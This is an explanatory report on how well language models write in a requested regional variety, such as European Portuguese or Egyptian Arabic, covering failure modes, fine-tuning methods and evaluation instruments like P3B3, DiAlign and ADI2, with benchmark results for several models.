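# Dialect and Regional-Variety Control in Language Models, and Fine-Tuning as a Remedy

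## What it means to ask a model for a regional variety

A regional variety is a form of a language that belongs to a place or a group of speakers, such as European Portuguese, Egyptian Arabic or British English. In each major language, a large language model has a default variety, which it writes when the prompt doesn't name one. The default is mostly Brazilian in Portuguese and the formal written standard in Arabic. Variety control is how much a model's output changes when the prompt requests a particular variety. If the output changes too little, developers can reword the prompt or fine-tune the model, which means training it further on text chosen for the purpose.

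EuroLLM is an EU-funded family of models whose website promises coverage of every official EU language. The European Open Source AI Index's *EuroLLM* entry dates the chat version of the family's largest model, EuroLLM-22B-Instruct, to December 2025. In *Critical failure*, a complaint on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, the user galisep wrote that this model consistently answered Portuguese prompts in Brazilian Portuguese. It used Brazilian gerunds, placed pronouns the Brazilian way and called a screen *tela* instead of the European *ecrã*. A developer signing as André, from the account andre-martins, replied that this was "not a critical issue" because Brazilian and European Portuguese are variants of one official language. He advised asking for European Portuguese in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message), which he said would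 mitigate the problem without completely solving it.

He also mentioned a separate project to tune EuroLLM for European Portuguese. This was probably AMALIA, a model built from the smaller EuroLLM-9B and described in *AMALIA Technical Report* (Simplício, Vinagre and colleagues, 2026), which André Martins co-wrote. galisep did not accept the answer and replied that the European variety should be the baseline, with no special prompt.

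The complaint mentions prompts in Portuguese but no request for the European variety, so it is evidence about the model's default, not about whether the model ignores instructions. The same model does far better when European Portuguese is requested. On *P3B3*, a set of Portuguese test conversations (Ferreira, Vieira and colleagues, 2026), it scored 22.5 with no variety named and 88.5 with European Portuguese requested, on a scale from 0 (fully Brazilian) to 100 (fully European). The developer offered a way to make a request, but galisep wanted a different default. Training can change the default or how the model responds to requests, and success with the default does not prove success with requests.

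### National standards, dialects and the case of Arabic

Portuguese, like English, is a pluricentric language, meaning that it has more than one codified standard, each with its own dictionaries and grammar books. "I am reading on the bus" is *Estou a ler no autocarro* in European Portuguese (pt-PT) and *Estou lendo no ônibus* in Brazilian Portuguese (pt-BR). A marker is any word, spelling or construction that signals one variety rather than another. This sentence has two markers, the noun for the bus and the choice between *a ler* and the gerund *lendo*. Pronoun position also differs (*chamo-me* against *me chamo*, "my name is"), as do some spellings and the usual word for "you", though *tu* and *você* both occur on each side of the Atlantic, so this last difference is only a tendency.

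Often a sentence has few markers of its variety. In one test sentence that Simplício and colleagues use, about going to the station to buy a ticket, the European and Brazilian versions differ only in whether the station is *de comboios* or *de trem*. Many short answers contain no marker and are equally good in Lisbon and São Paulo.

A dialect in the narrower sense lacks that codified standard. *DiaLLM* (Painter, Srirag and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Northern British customer's message about a late parcel: "Me parcel's not arrived; summat were up wi' the courier." *Me* for "my", *summat* for "something" and *were* with a singular subject all mark the dialect, but no dictionary or school sets a standard way to write it. Speakers may prefer not to have one. In *What Do Dialect Speakers Want?* (Blaschke, Purschke and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 327 speakers of German dialects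 and related regional languages, 65% opposed a standard spelling for their dialect, although 66% write it at least occasionally. Country names are also imprecise labels for dialects. *Egyptian Arabic* covers both the speech of Cairo and the Sa'idi dialect of Upper Egypt, which existing datasets heavily under-represent, according to *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (2026).

Arabic has a further complication, which linguists call diglossia: one community uses two forms of the language for different purposes. Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) is the language of formal writing and the news. Nobody grows up speaking it; people learn a local dialect at home and MSA later, at school. The dialects are also far from one another. Robinson, Abdelmoneim and colleagues (2024), in *AL-QASIDA*, cite a comparison of Moroccan and Egyptian Arabic to Spanish and Romanian for mutual intelligibility, and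 they illustrate the distances with a sentence that shares no word across three varieties:

| Variety | "I want to tell you something very good" | "I want" | "something" | "very" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSA | أريد أن أخبرك بشيء جيد جداً | *urīd* | *shayʾ* | *jiddan* |
| Egyptian | عايز اقلك حاجة كويسة أوي | *ʿāyiz* | *ḥāga* | *awi* |
| Jordanian | بدي قولك اشي كتير منيح | *biddi* | *ishi* | *ktīr* |

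A model that answers a user in Lisbon in Brazilian Portuguese is using the wrong country's standard. If it answers a casual message from Cairo in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), the reply is correct Arabic, and Egyptians write MSA themselves in other settings, but it sounds unnaturally formal.

### Four abilities that are easy to confuse

Understanding a variety means acting correctly on text written in it. Most current models do this reasonably well for large varieties. Painter and colleagues observe that a modern model will understand the parcel complaint in Indian, Northern British or Australian English, but will answer all three customers in standard American English. Robinson and colleagues found a similar gap in six chat models from 2024, which translated Arabic dialects into English better than the reverse. That result is weak evidence on its own, because translation scores for different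 target languages are not strictly comparable. But the models also showed no perceptible loss of fluency when they did write dialect, which suggests that they could write it and mostly did not.

Identifying a variety means naming it from a sample. *DialectLLM* (Vicinanza et al., 2026) tested 17 models on nine national varieties of English. The best model averaged about 70% accuracy, and no model reached 40% on Canadian English. Misidentifying the variety can cause later errors. For example, a shopping assistant asked to order red pants should buy trousers for an American and underwear for a Briton.

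Variety control is a model's ability to write in a regional variety on request. A model can write in a variety by default without having this control, and vice versa. AMALIA writes European Portuguese when the prompt names no variety, but when Ferreira and colleagues asked for Brazilian Portuguese, it kept more European features than any of the other 19 models in their test.

Users often write in a dialect without naming it, and the model has to infer which variety to use in its reply. Robinson and colleagues tested this separately from explicit requests made in English. Llama 3.1 was among the best models at continuing in the user's dialect, but it could not produce a dialect at all when asked to in English. A tester who tries only one kind of prompt can easily misjudge a model's ability to write in dialect.

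A model should understand many dialect features that it should not write. Much work on English dialects relies on eWAVE, a linguists' database of 235 grammatical features across 77 varieties of English. Oh and colleagues asked native annotators, linguists where possible, which of those features belonged in a model's replies. For some dialects, the annotators rejected up to 90% of them. Every annotator, for instance, recognised the filler *like* ("I am, like, really tired") as common in speech but did not want a model to write it.

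### How the output goes wrong

The most obvious failure is an answer written entirely in the wrong variety. *AL-QASIDA* reports that one of its authors needed 14 turns to get ChatGPT to write in Egyptian Arabic.

Leakage is the appearance of another variety's words, spellings or grammar in text meant to be in the requested variety. Linguists who read outputs for Ferreira and colleagues found that weaker models, when asked for European Portuguese, often mixed Brazilian grammar with a partly European vocabulary. Checking only for European words such as *autocarro* ("bus") would miss the Brazilian grammar. Annotators for *Alexandria* (2026), a dataset of translations into Arabic dialects, used a five-point scale that separates leakage from outright failure. A 5 means authentic dialect with no Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), a 3 means an awkward mixture of the two, a 2 means correct Arabic that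 is simply MSA, and a 1 means the wrong dialect or gibberish.

Drift is a return towards the default variety during a conversation. Ferreira and colleagues gave the instruction only in the opening message and tracked the score over three turns. Models that began with strong European Portuguese generally kept it, while those that began weakly tended to shift towards Brazilian Portuguese. A test with only one question and answer would miss this drift.

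A model can also overdo a variety. Annotators for *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) had to flag text that piled up dialect features "in a way a real speaker would not". Oh and colleagues give an example from an earlier method, in which a language model applied eWAVE rules to a request for tips on tidying a linen closet. The result, meant to be Irish English, included "Thou have any tips", and Irish annotators called the *thou* archaic. Models can overdo national standards too. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Systemic hypercorrection exclusive to European Portuguese (PT-PT)*, a user reports that a model wrote *circulacção* for *circulação*, apparently by applying an old Portuguese spelling pattern to a word that never had it.

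A model can underuse a dialect's real grammar and still stereotype its speakers. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found this in Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 27B and GPT-4o mini, all from 2024, with stereotypes about the speakers' upbringing.

### The training terms

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. The developer feeds the model trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusts its weights, the numbers inside it, so that it gets better at predicting the next token. Post-training is all the later training that turns this text predictor into an assistant.

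Continued pretraining resumes next-token prediction, in this case on plain text in the target variety. Painter and colleagues did this with about 20 million tokens from 18 varieties of English. The AMALIA team did something similar on a larger scale when it changed the last phase of EuroLLM-9B's pretraining to include 5.8 billion tokens from Portugal's web archive.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example prompts paired with the desired answers, which have to be in the regional variety the model is meant to learn. Painter and colleagues produced their answers with a program that rewrites standard English according to eWAVE features.

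Preference tuning makes a model more likely to give answers that are preferred over rejected alternatives, or that score well on an automatic reward. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the developer supplies fixed pairs of answers, such as a dialect version (preferred) and the standard English original (rejected). In reward-based methods such as group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to each prompt, a scoring program rates them, and training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely.

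LoRA (low-rank adaptation) does this kind of training with fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning, which changes every weight. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix *W* and learns two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product is added to it, so the layer uses *W* + *BA*. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank (the width of the thin matrices) of 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

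Painter and colleagues based their experiments on the premise that post-training can shape what a model writes but cannot supply a dialect that its weights do not already contain. If they are right, a variety that is nearly absent from pretraining needs continued pretraining first, while one the model already writes on request may need only a little post-training. Either stage can also cause forgetting, the loss of an ability the model had before.

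### Who is affected, and who wants replies in dialect

Brazilians make up more than 70% of native Portuguese speakers, so a Brazilian default suits most users. In *Tradutor*, Sousa, Almasian and colleagues (2025) point out that it serves people in Portugal and Mozambique poorly, including in health care and the courts, where exact wording matters. Robinson and colleagues note that many Arabic speakers with little education are not proficient in Modern Standard Arabic. An assistant that writes only in that variety serves them worst.

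Not every speaker wants an answer in dialect. In the German survey, 71% of respondents favoured voice assistants that understand dialect, 48% favoured voice assistants that answer in it, and 34% favoured chatbots that answer in it. Several worried that the output would not match their own dialect. The respondents were volunteers judging hypothetical products. Their views also varied by region, and Low German speakers were keener on dialect replies from chatbots than other respondents in Germany and Austria.

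Experiments with African American English had similar results. In *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Chechelnitsky and colleagues (2025) had 498 speakers answer hard questions about short videos, with suggestions from one assistant in standard American English and another in African American English. The speakers accepted the standard-English suggestions more often, and trusted and preferred that assistant. In *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) asked 12 speakers to rate text chatbots at three strengths of dialect, and the standard-English version scored best on every quality. The strongest dialect setting scored worst, probably because it relied on phonetic respelling that read as caricature. An African American voice improved eight speakers' ratings of spoken chatbots, most of all when the wording was standard English.

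In both studies, listeners heard a dialect they hadn't asked for, and in Finch's, its quality was part of what they disliked. The results are a good reason not to switch varieties based on a guess about who the user is, but they are much less informative about users who request one. *LLM Alignment for the Arabs* (2025) suggests that the same person might want MSA for one task, the local dialect for another, and English or French for a third, and no single default can provide all of them.

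## How to test whether a model wrote in the variety requested

A useful test measures which variety a model writes by default and which it writes when asked for a specific one, using the same prompts so that only the instruction changes. Ferreira and colleagues built P3B3 this way for Portuguese, and the design works for any pair of varieties.

### Running the test

The first step is to write prompts that name no variety but force the model to choose between markers. One P3B3 conversation opens with *O meu carro está na oficina. Que transportes posso usar como alternativa?* ("My car is at the garage. What transport can I use instead?"). Almost any helpful answer mentions a bus, so the model must write *autocarro* or *ônibus*. Two linguists wrote 74 such conversations, containing 203 user messages, about everyday subjects such as transport and shopping, where the two vocabularies often differ.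 They worded later messages to make sense whatever the model had answered. Complete neutrality is hard to reach, though. Even the prompt about the car may lean slightly European, because the article in *o meu carro* is close to obligatory in Portugal and optional in Brazil.

Using existing questions as test prompts takes less work. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) sampled 300 search queries and 300 Reddit questions, after discarding any that contained one of 3,626 distinctively American or British words. This removes hints from the prompt, but it does not guarantee that the answer will need a marker of either variety.

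Testing whether a model follows a dialect that the user writes in but never names requires prompts in that dialect. Robinson and colleagues had native speakers translate eight instruction templates into each Arabic dialect, then inserted sentences from tweets, song lyrics, travel phrases and encyclopedia-style text. Before scoring, they deleted any copy of the prompt from the output so that a model wouldn't get credit for merely repeating the user's Egyptian Arabic.

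The tester then runs every prompt three times: with no instruction about variety, with a request for variety A, and with a request for variety B. The two requests should differ only in the name of the variety. Nayeem and Rafiei asked for "English" and for "British English (en-GB)" but never for American English, so their results show a model's default and its response to the British request, but not how far it can move toward American English.

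Ferreira's team used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable next token, to keep chance out of the comparison, as did Nayeem and Rafiei. Most users get randomly sampled answers, which can vary a lot. Robinson and colleagues found that models mostly wrote pure Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) and occasionally switched to dialect, with no obvious trigger in the prompt. An average dialect score of 0.2 could therefore mean that every reply is slightly dialectal or that one in five is fully dialectal. Sampling several answers per prompt and checking the spread of their scores distinguishes these cases.

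After the opening instruction, the model answers each message with the whole conversation in its context, and the tester scores each answer separately. P3B3 can track drift over only three turns, because 43 of its 74 conversations reach a third message and only eight reach a fourth. It helps to compare the same conversations at every turn, because a change in the mix of topics can look like a change in the model.

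Answer length can mislead in a similar way. In Nayeem and Rafiei's test, answers to the British request scored 47% American when they had 50 words or fewer and 61% when they had more than 150. This comparison reflects a difference between models, not drift within long answers, because every answer over 150 words came from one small model, StableLM-2-1.6B. DiAlign, their scoring method, labelled about two thirds of that model's answers American overall.

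It helps to check that the output is in the right language before scoring its variety, because a Portuguese variety classifier would still score Spanish text. Nearly all the models in P3B3 answered in Portuguese 99% of the time, but OLMo-3-7B did so 94% of the time and sometimes wrote in Spanish.

### Computing the default and the control range

On P3B3's scale from Brazilian (0) to European (100), the default is the average score with no variety named. The control range is the average score when the prompt requests European Portuguese minus the average when it requests Brazilian. EuroLLM-22B, the model in galisep's complaint, gives a worked example. Ferreira and colleagues scored its answers with two trained classifiers, PeroVaz and PtBrVId, and with Google's Gemini-3-Flash acting as a judge:

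| Instrument | No variety named | Brazilian requested | European requested | Control range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PeroVaz | 38.1 | 35.6 | 70.3 | 34.7 |
| PtBrVId | 25.3 | 10.7 | 87.7 | 77.0 |
| Gemini judge | 22.5 | 9.6 | 88.5 | 78.9 |

All three instruments scored the same answers and their results agree in direction, but PeroVaz gives less than half the control range of the others. Its averages for the 20 models tested all lie between 23.6 and 79.7, well short of either end of its scale. Control ranges are comparable only when they come from the same instrument.

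The difference also doesn't show which request failed. A model that scores 60 and 0 has the same control range as one that scores 100 and 40, though the first struggles to write European Portuguese and the second Brazilian. A report should give both scores alongside the difference.

### Marker lists

The simplest test uses a list of paired American and British forms, such as *color* and *colour*. If the American forms occur *A* times in the model's output and the British forms *B* times, the American share is *A* / (*A* + *B*). Nayeem and Rafiei compiled 1,813 pairs, of which 1,538 differ in spelling and 275 are different words, such as *flashlight* and *torch*. With a list, a developer can see exactly which words came from the wrong variety.

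An answer that contains no word from the list gives no evidence of its variety, so a tester should not count it as a success. Some listed words have several meanings. *Post* is the British counterpart of *mail*, but in one dataset it frequently meant an online post, so Nayeem and Rafiei removed the pair for that dataset. Their list treats *organize* as American, although Oxford University Press also prefers that spelling. A word list also misses "The team are winning" and "at the weekend", because none of the words in them is British on its own.

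### DiAlign's frequency ratios

DiAlign, which Nayeem and Rafiei designed, picks up evidence of that kind by comparing how often short phrases occur in American and British books. It cuts a text into every overlapping sequence of two to five words, which gives 190 phrases for a 50-word answer. It discards phrases that contain names of people, organisations or places, and phrases made up only of very common words such as *of the*. For each remaining phrase it looks up *A*, the phrase's frequency in American books from 1950 to 2022, and *B*, its frequency in British books, and drops the phrase if either is zero. It then computes a log ratio and a weight:

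*LR* = log₂(*A* / *B*)

*w* = |*A* − *B*| / (*A* + *B*), multiplied by 1.5 if the phrase contains a word from the marker list

A positive *LR* means that the phrase leans American, and a negative one means that it leans British. The weight shrinks the contribution of phrases that are about equally common on both sides. DiAlign adds up *LR* × *w* over the American-leaning phrases to get *S*(American), and does the same with the absolute value of *LR* over the British-leaning ones to get *S*(British). The final score is

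*P*(American) = *S*(American) / (*S*(American) + *S*(British))

and the text gets the label of whichever variety scores above one half.

For example, a text might contain two usable phrases, with frequencies invented here for illustration. "At the weekend" is eight times as common in British books, so its log ratio is −3, its weight is 7/9, and it adds 2.33 to the British total. "The train station" is twice as common in American books, so its log ratio is 1, its weight is 1/3, and it adds 0.33 to the American total. *P*(American) is 0.33 / 2.67, or about 0.13, so DiAlign labels the text British.

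Nayeem and Rafiei tested DiAlign on 750 American news summaries from HuffPost and 750 British ones from the BBC, and it labelled 93.18% of them correctly. Without the weighting and the marker-list bonus, accuracy fell only to 91.31%, so most of the signal comes from the plain frequency ratios. Using only books from 2000 onwards made almost no difference (92.91%). However, the summaries were classed as American or British by where they were published, and the two outlets also differ in subject matter and house style. Removing names limits how much these differences can raise DiAlign's accuracy but does not rule out an effect.

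DiAlign also has to choose between two varieties. It has no label for Irish or Australian English, or for text that would pass anywhere.

### Correcting for an instrument's errors

A tester who knows a tool's error rates can correct its results. Suppose the tester requests British English and DiAlign labels 45% of the answers American, roughly its result for GPT-4o on search queries. Some of those answers are probably British English that DiAlign mislabelled.

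DiAlign's validation figures imply that it mislabels about 9.9% of British texts as American. Its recall was 96.25%, so it correctly labelled about 722 of the 750 American texts. Its precision was 90.67%, meaning that 90.67% of the texts it labelled American really were, so it must have labelled about 796 texts American (722 / 0.9067). About 74 of those were British, out of 750 British texts in total.

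If *p* is the true share of American answers, the observed share combines correct labels with false ones:

0.45 = 0.9625*p* + 0.099(1 − *p*)

*p* = (0.45 − 0.099) / (0.9625 − 0.099) ≈ 0.41

The corrected figure is 41% if the precision and recall are for American English, the variety under study. If they are for British English, the same arithmetic gives about 48%. Testers who publish error rates should give them separately for each variety so that readers don't have to guess which one they describe.

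The correction is also smaller than the sampling error. With 300 answers, the 95% margin on an observed 45% is about 5.6 percentage points either way, and the correction widens it to about 6.5. Distinguishing 41% from 45% requires more prompts as well as a better instrument.

Above all, the correction assumes that DiAlign makes the same errors on short model answers as on news. Genre is a bigger worry than length. The news texts averaged 34 words (American) and 25 words (British), not far from the 50 words the models had to write, but a chatty explanation of why the sky is blue has little in common with a BBC news summary.

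### Trained classifiers

A classifier's error rates sometimes differ greatly between human text and model output. Painter and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish varieties of English. On held-out human text, it reached a macro F1 of 0.766 (a score that combines precision and recall, averaged over the varieties). On text from their own models, it labelled nearly all the British English as Australian. They attribute this to the style of the training texts, and they used human and language-model judges for British English instead.

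No correction can fix the results of a classifier that assigns a given label to British and Australian text equally often, because the two rates in the denominator above are then equal and the formula divides by zero. The only way to guard against this is to validate the classifier on model output that native speakers have labelled.

A classifier trained on labelled examples can learn any difference between them, including differences unrelated to variety. Sousa and colleagues report that the corpus behind PtBrVId includes news, legal, literary and social media text, and that each text is labelled by its source. Newspapers from Lisbon and São Paulo differ in the topics they cover as well as in their grammar, so a classifier can learn to tell them apart by topic. PeroVaz and PtBrVId also accept only short inputs, so Ferreira and colleagues scored long answers in overlapping windows and averaged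 the results.

They validated their instruments on model output, which makes their figures more useful than accuracy on news. Two linguists rated 200 answers from 12 models, drawn equally from the three kinds of run, on a scale from 0 (Brazilian) to 10 (European). They marked 11.5% of the answers as invalid. On the rest, the results were:

| Compared with expert ratings | Weighted kappa | Average difference (0–10 scale) |
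|---|---|---|
| Another expert | 0.69 | 2.07 |
| PeroVaz | 0.42 | 2.43 |
| PtBrVId | 0.57 | 2.66 |
| Gemma-4-31B as judge | 0.75–0.78 | 1.71–1.95 |
| Gemini-3-Flash as judge | 0.79–0.81 | 1.58–1.79 |

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. This version weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so confusing a 0 with a 10 counts a hundred times as much as confusing a 5 with a 6. The classifiers take little compute and rank the models in broadly the same order as the judge, so they are suitable for frequent checks during training. But with kappas of 0.42 and 0.57, they are too unreliable to settle a close comparison.

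### Scoring Arabic dialects

Arabic output can fail by being too formal or by being the wrong country's dialect, and one classifier rarely detects both. Robinson and colleagues combined two in a score called ADI2. The first, ALDi, rates how dialectal a text is, from 0 (pure MSA) to 1 (fully dialectal), without regard to country. The second gives a probability for each country but does not separate dialect from MSA. ADI2 multiplies them:

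ADI2 = dialectness × probability of the requested country

With invented numbers, three replies to a request for Egyptian Arabic might score as follows:

| Reply | Dialectness | Probability of Egypt | ADI2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian dialect | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| MSA that resembles Egyptian writing | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.035 |
| Moroccan dialect | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Only a reply that passes both tests gets a high score. A tester can't tell from a low score which test the reply failed, since the last two replies score almost the same, so the tester should keep both factors as well as their product. In Robinson's tests, the reason for a low score was usually formality. When the request was in English, dialectness alone correlated with ADI2 at 0.99, so models that missed the requested dialect were generally writing MSA rather than another dialect.

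Robinson and colleagues used the classifier's probability for the requested country instead of its single best guess because dialects overlap. Many written sentences are equally good in Syria, Jordan and Palestine. If an annotator labelled such a sentence Jordanian and the classifier labels it Syrian, a conventional test counts this as an error. Robinson and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 66% of a single-label classifier's supposed errors were not errors.

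Using probabilities reduces this problem but does not remove it. If the classifier divides its probability equally among the three countries, a flawless Syrian reply with a dialectness of 0.8 scores only 0.8 × 1/3, or about 0.27. Robinson and colleagues therefore also report a regional score, which adds up the probabilities of all the countries in a region (the Maghreb, the Nile Valley, the Levant or the Gulf) before multiplying. The same reply then scores 0.8. However, the regional score cannot detect a Syrian answer to a request for Palestinian Arabic.

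Test results can be even more misleading when the labels do not match the varieties requested. Al Kautsar, Almheiri and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues*, asked models to continue conversations in the dialects of 13 countries. They checked the replies with GlotLID, a program that assigns standard language codes to text, but those codes do not correspond neatly to countries. When the codes had to match exactly, GPT-5 scored zero for the Emirates, Yemen, Libya and Sudan, even though a language-model judge gave the same replies between 0.92 and 0.95 out of 1. The researchers describe Gulf replies that scored zero as clearly colloquial and plausible for the region. When they grouped the codes by region, GPT-5 scored 0.61 for the Gulf and 0.93 for North Africa.

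Two much weaker models also scored exactly zero for the same four countries. When strong and weak models all score zero, the most likely explanation is that the measuring tool cannot produce the right answer. Running a single native text through it would have revealed this fault.

### Language models as judges

A language model can judge an answer's variety. Ferreira and colleagues asked Gemini-3-Flash for a score from 0 to 10 and its reasoning. They varied the language and detail of the instructions, and how much of the conversation the judge saw. The best version, in Portuguese, showed the judge one answer at a time and gave examples from 11 linguistic categories, such as pronoun placement and spelling. It reached a kappa of 0.81, against 0.79 for the plainest English version, so the wording mattered little.

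The judge agreed with the experts more than they agreed with each other. This can happen when the judge is compared with the average of several raters, because averaging cancels some of each person's quirks. It does not mean the judge is a better linguist than the experts. The result also covers two well-documented national standards. Robinson and colleagues used human raters to assess fluency and understanding in Arabic dialects, noting that language-model judges are less accurate in varieties with little training data.

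A judge model may favour its own output. Gemini-3-Flash gave its own European Portuguese 99.8 out of 100. Ferreira and colleagues repeated the scoring with Gemma-4-31B, which gave it 98.7. Across 20 models and three kinds of run, the two judges' averages never differed by more than 5.4 points, and Gemma rated its own European Portuguese slightly lower than Gemini did. Favouritism is therefore not a serious problem in P3B3, although Google makes both judges and they may miss the same errors.

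The Arabic results are less reassuring. Al Kautsar and colleagues had GPT-5 rate translations from MSA into dialect, from 1 to 5. It gave its own translations an average of 4.53 and those by native speakers 3.86. Self-preference may explain part of this gap, but not all of it, because GPT-5 also rated Gemini 2.5 Pro's translations (4.19) above the native speakers'. The human translators had instructions to avoid literal translation, which could have lost them marks for faithfulness. The researchers also acknowledge that the formal style of the originals influenced some translations, which could have lost them marks for dialect. Using a judge from another developer would at least rule out self-preference.

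GPT-5's ratings were compared with human ones only for faithfulness and fluency, not for whether the dialect was right. Agreement also depended on which model's output GPT-5 was rating. On its own translations into dialect, GPT-5 differed from the human raters by 0.76 of a point or less on average. On the fluency of Emirati translations by a much weaker model, Qwen3-8B, it differed by 3.4 points out of a possible 4. A judge that is accurate on good output may therefore be useless for the poor output a developer is trying to fix.

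Painter and colleagues avoided self-grading by using Phi-4, a Microsoft model from outside the families they were testing. They asked which of two answers was more dialectal: one from a model fine-tuned on dialect or one from an ordinary chat model. In one condition Phi-4 also received the eWAVE list of grammatical features for the variety. The table shows how often each judge chose the fine-tuned model, with human ties left out:

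| Variety | Human raters | Phi-4 | Phi-4 with feature list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern British | 87% | 32% | 60% |
| Indian | 84% | 71% | 96% |
| Australian | 48% | 43% | 81% |

Giving Phi-4 the list of eWAVE features made it favour the fine-tuned model more often in every case. Its judgements moved closer to those of the human raters for Northern British English but much further from them for Australian English. The fine-tuning data contained the same features, so a judge with the list is partly checking whether the training worked, rather than whether a speaker would recognise the result. Counting features that were rewarded in training is circular in the same way, and Painter and colleagues treat those counts only as a diagnostic.

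### Native speakers

Native speakers are the final authority on whether text sounds right, but ratings from only a few of them are noisy. Even the two Portuguese specialists differed by about two points out of ten on a typical answer. Painter and colleagues used two raters per variety, chosen for their self-reported familiarity with it. For Australian English, the raters' agreement was 0.02 on AC1, a measure where 0 is chance level. The 48% in the table above may therefore mean either that the fine-tuning achieved nothing or that the two raters could not agree on what sounds Australian.

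Ties matter as much as wins. When the same study compared two ways of training a model for Indian English, the raters called a tie in 28 of 50 judgements. They preferred one method in 55% of the other 22, or 12 votes to 10. This suggests that the raters mostly could not tell the outputs apart.

Raters also need a label for texts that belong to both varieties. DSL-TL, a collection of Portuguese news texts that Sousa and colleagues used, has the labels "European", "Brazilian" and "both". Without the "both" label, raters must guess on every sentence that has no marker of either variety, and their guesses appear in the data as disagreement.

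Because careful human rating is slow, it is often best used to validate a faster method. A few hundred answers, drawn from weak and strong models and from all three kinds of run, are enough to reveal a classifier that gives nearly every answer the same label or a judge whose ratings disagree with those of the speakers.

### A ceiling from native text, and a separate score for quality

No test gives all genuine text a perfect score, so a model's score should be compared with that of native text. To measure translation into European Portuguese, Sousa and colleagues ran a classifier on the model's translations and on human reference translations of the same sentences. They then divided the share of the model's translations that it labelled European by the share of the human ones. If the classifier labels 72% of the model's sentences and 80% of the human ones as European, the model scores 0.9.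 The division accounts for sentences that would be identical in Brazilian Portuguese, which the classifier can only guess at, but not for Brazilian sentences that it wrongly labels as European.

The ceiling can be low. In Al Kautsar's data, native speakers' dialect translations averaged only 0.61 on ALDi's scale of dialectness. ADI2 multiplies the ALDi score by a probability, so text like theirs could not average more than 0.61 even if the country classifier were always certain and correct. Against that ceiling, an ADI2 of 0.4 is respectable. Spontaneous dialect might score higher than these translations, so the native text should match the test in genre. A model can also exceed the ceiling, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did with 0.67, which may mean that it overdoes the dialect or that the human translations were a little stiff.

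The best native sample consists of speakers of both varieties answering the test's own prompts. Their answers supply the ceiling, the error rates for the correction and a floor, which is the score that the instrument gives to genuine text in the other variety. A model's score then becomes

(model − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

where 0 means no closer to the requested variety than text by speakers of the other one, and 1 means level with its native speakers.

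These scores don't measure the quality of an answer. A model can write perfect European Portuguese and still give the wrong information. In the Arabic translation test, Gemma-2-9B reached a dialectness of 0.53, close to the native speakers' 0.61, but GPT-5 gave it 1.9 out of 5 for preserving the meaning. A tester who looked only at dialectness would have ranked it above ALLaM-7B, an Arabic-centred model that scored 0.46 for dialectness and 4.2 for meaning.

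Quality therefore has to be measured separately, on the same outputs. Sousa and colleagues used BLEU and ROUGE, which count words and phrases shared with a reference translation, and COMET, which is trained to predict human ratings. Word-matching scores are least reliable for dialects without a standard spelling, because a correct word in an unexpected spelling counts as a mistake. They can also be high for a model that just copies its input, since neighbouring varieties share so many words. To guard against this, Robinson and colleagues also scored the untranslated source text. In many cases, models' translations between MSA and a dialect were further from the reference than the source text was.

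## How well models follow requests for a variety

The best models tested in 2026 write almost purely in European Portuguese when a prompt asks for it. Small and older models often fail at the same request, and most models have more trouble with dialects that lack a written standard. Many published results describe models from 2024 and early 2025, so they may not hold for current models.

### European and Brazilian Portuguese

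In June 2026, Ferreira and colleagues published P3B3 scores for 20 models, on the scale from 0 (fully Brazilian) to 100 (fully European). The table gives the Gemini judge's averages for 17 of them, omitting AMALIA and the two Gervásio models, which were tuned for European Portuguese.

| Model | No variety named | Brazilian requested | European requested | Control range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 17.7 | 15.8 | 23.3 | 7.5 |
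| Qwen3-8B | 10.4 | 7.9 | 32.7 | 24.8 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 16.6 | 10.5 | 42.8 | 32.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.6 | 10.6 | 47.7 | 37.1 |
| Salamandra-7B | 34.5 | 20.7 | 52.8 | 32.1 |
| Apertus-8B | 20.3 | 14.7 | 61.0 | 46.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 15.3 | 6.7 | 67.8 | 61.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 35.1 | 12.2 | 86.1 | 73.9 |
| Apertus-70B | 16.1 | 8.6 | 86.3 | 77.7 |
| Sabiá-4 | 8.1 | 4.6 | 87.2 | 82.6 |
| EuroLLM-22B | 22.5 | 9.6 | 88.5 | 78.9 |
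| Ministral-3-14B | 17.8 | 4.2 | 90.7 | 86.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 23.4 | 4.9 | 92.9 | 88.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 44.5 | 11.9 | 93.3 | 81.4 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 21.9 | 4.2 | 94.4 | 90.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 49.2 | 7.3 | 98.0 | 90.7 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 63.7 | 4.1 | 99.8 | 95.7 |

When the prompt requested European Portuguese, ten of these models scored above 86 and the other seven scored below 68. Requests for Brazilian Portuguese almost always worked, but most models needed to change little because they already defaulted to Brazilian. Gemini-3-Flash leaned slightly European by default, so both requests required a large change. It scored 4.1 when asked for Brazilian and 99.8 when asked for European.

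A model's default variety does not reliably predict how well it follows a request for a particular variety. Sabiá-4, a commercial model specialised for Brazilian Portuguese, had the most Brazilian default in the test but scored 87.2 when the prompt asked for European Portuguese. Salamandra-7B had a more European default than most models but scored only 52.8 with the same request.

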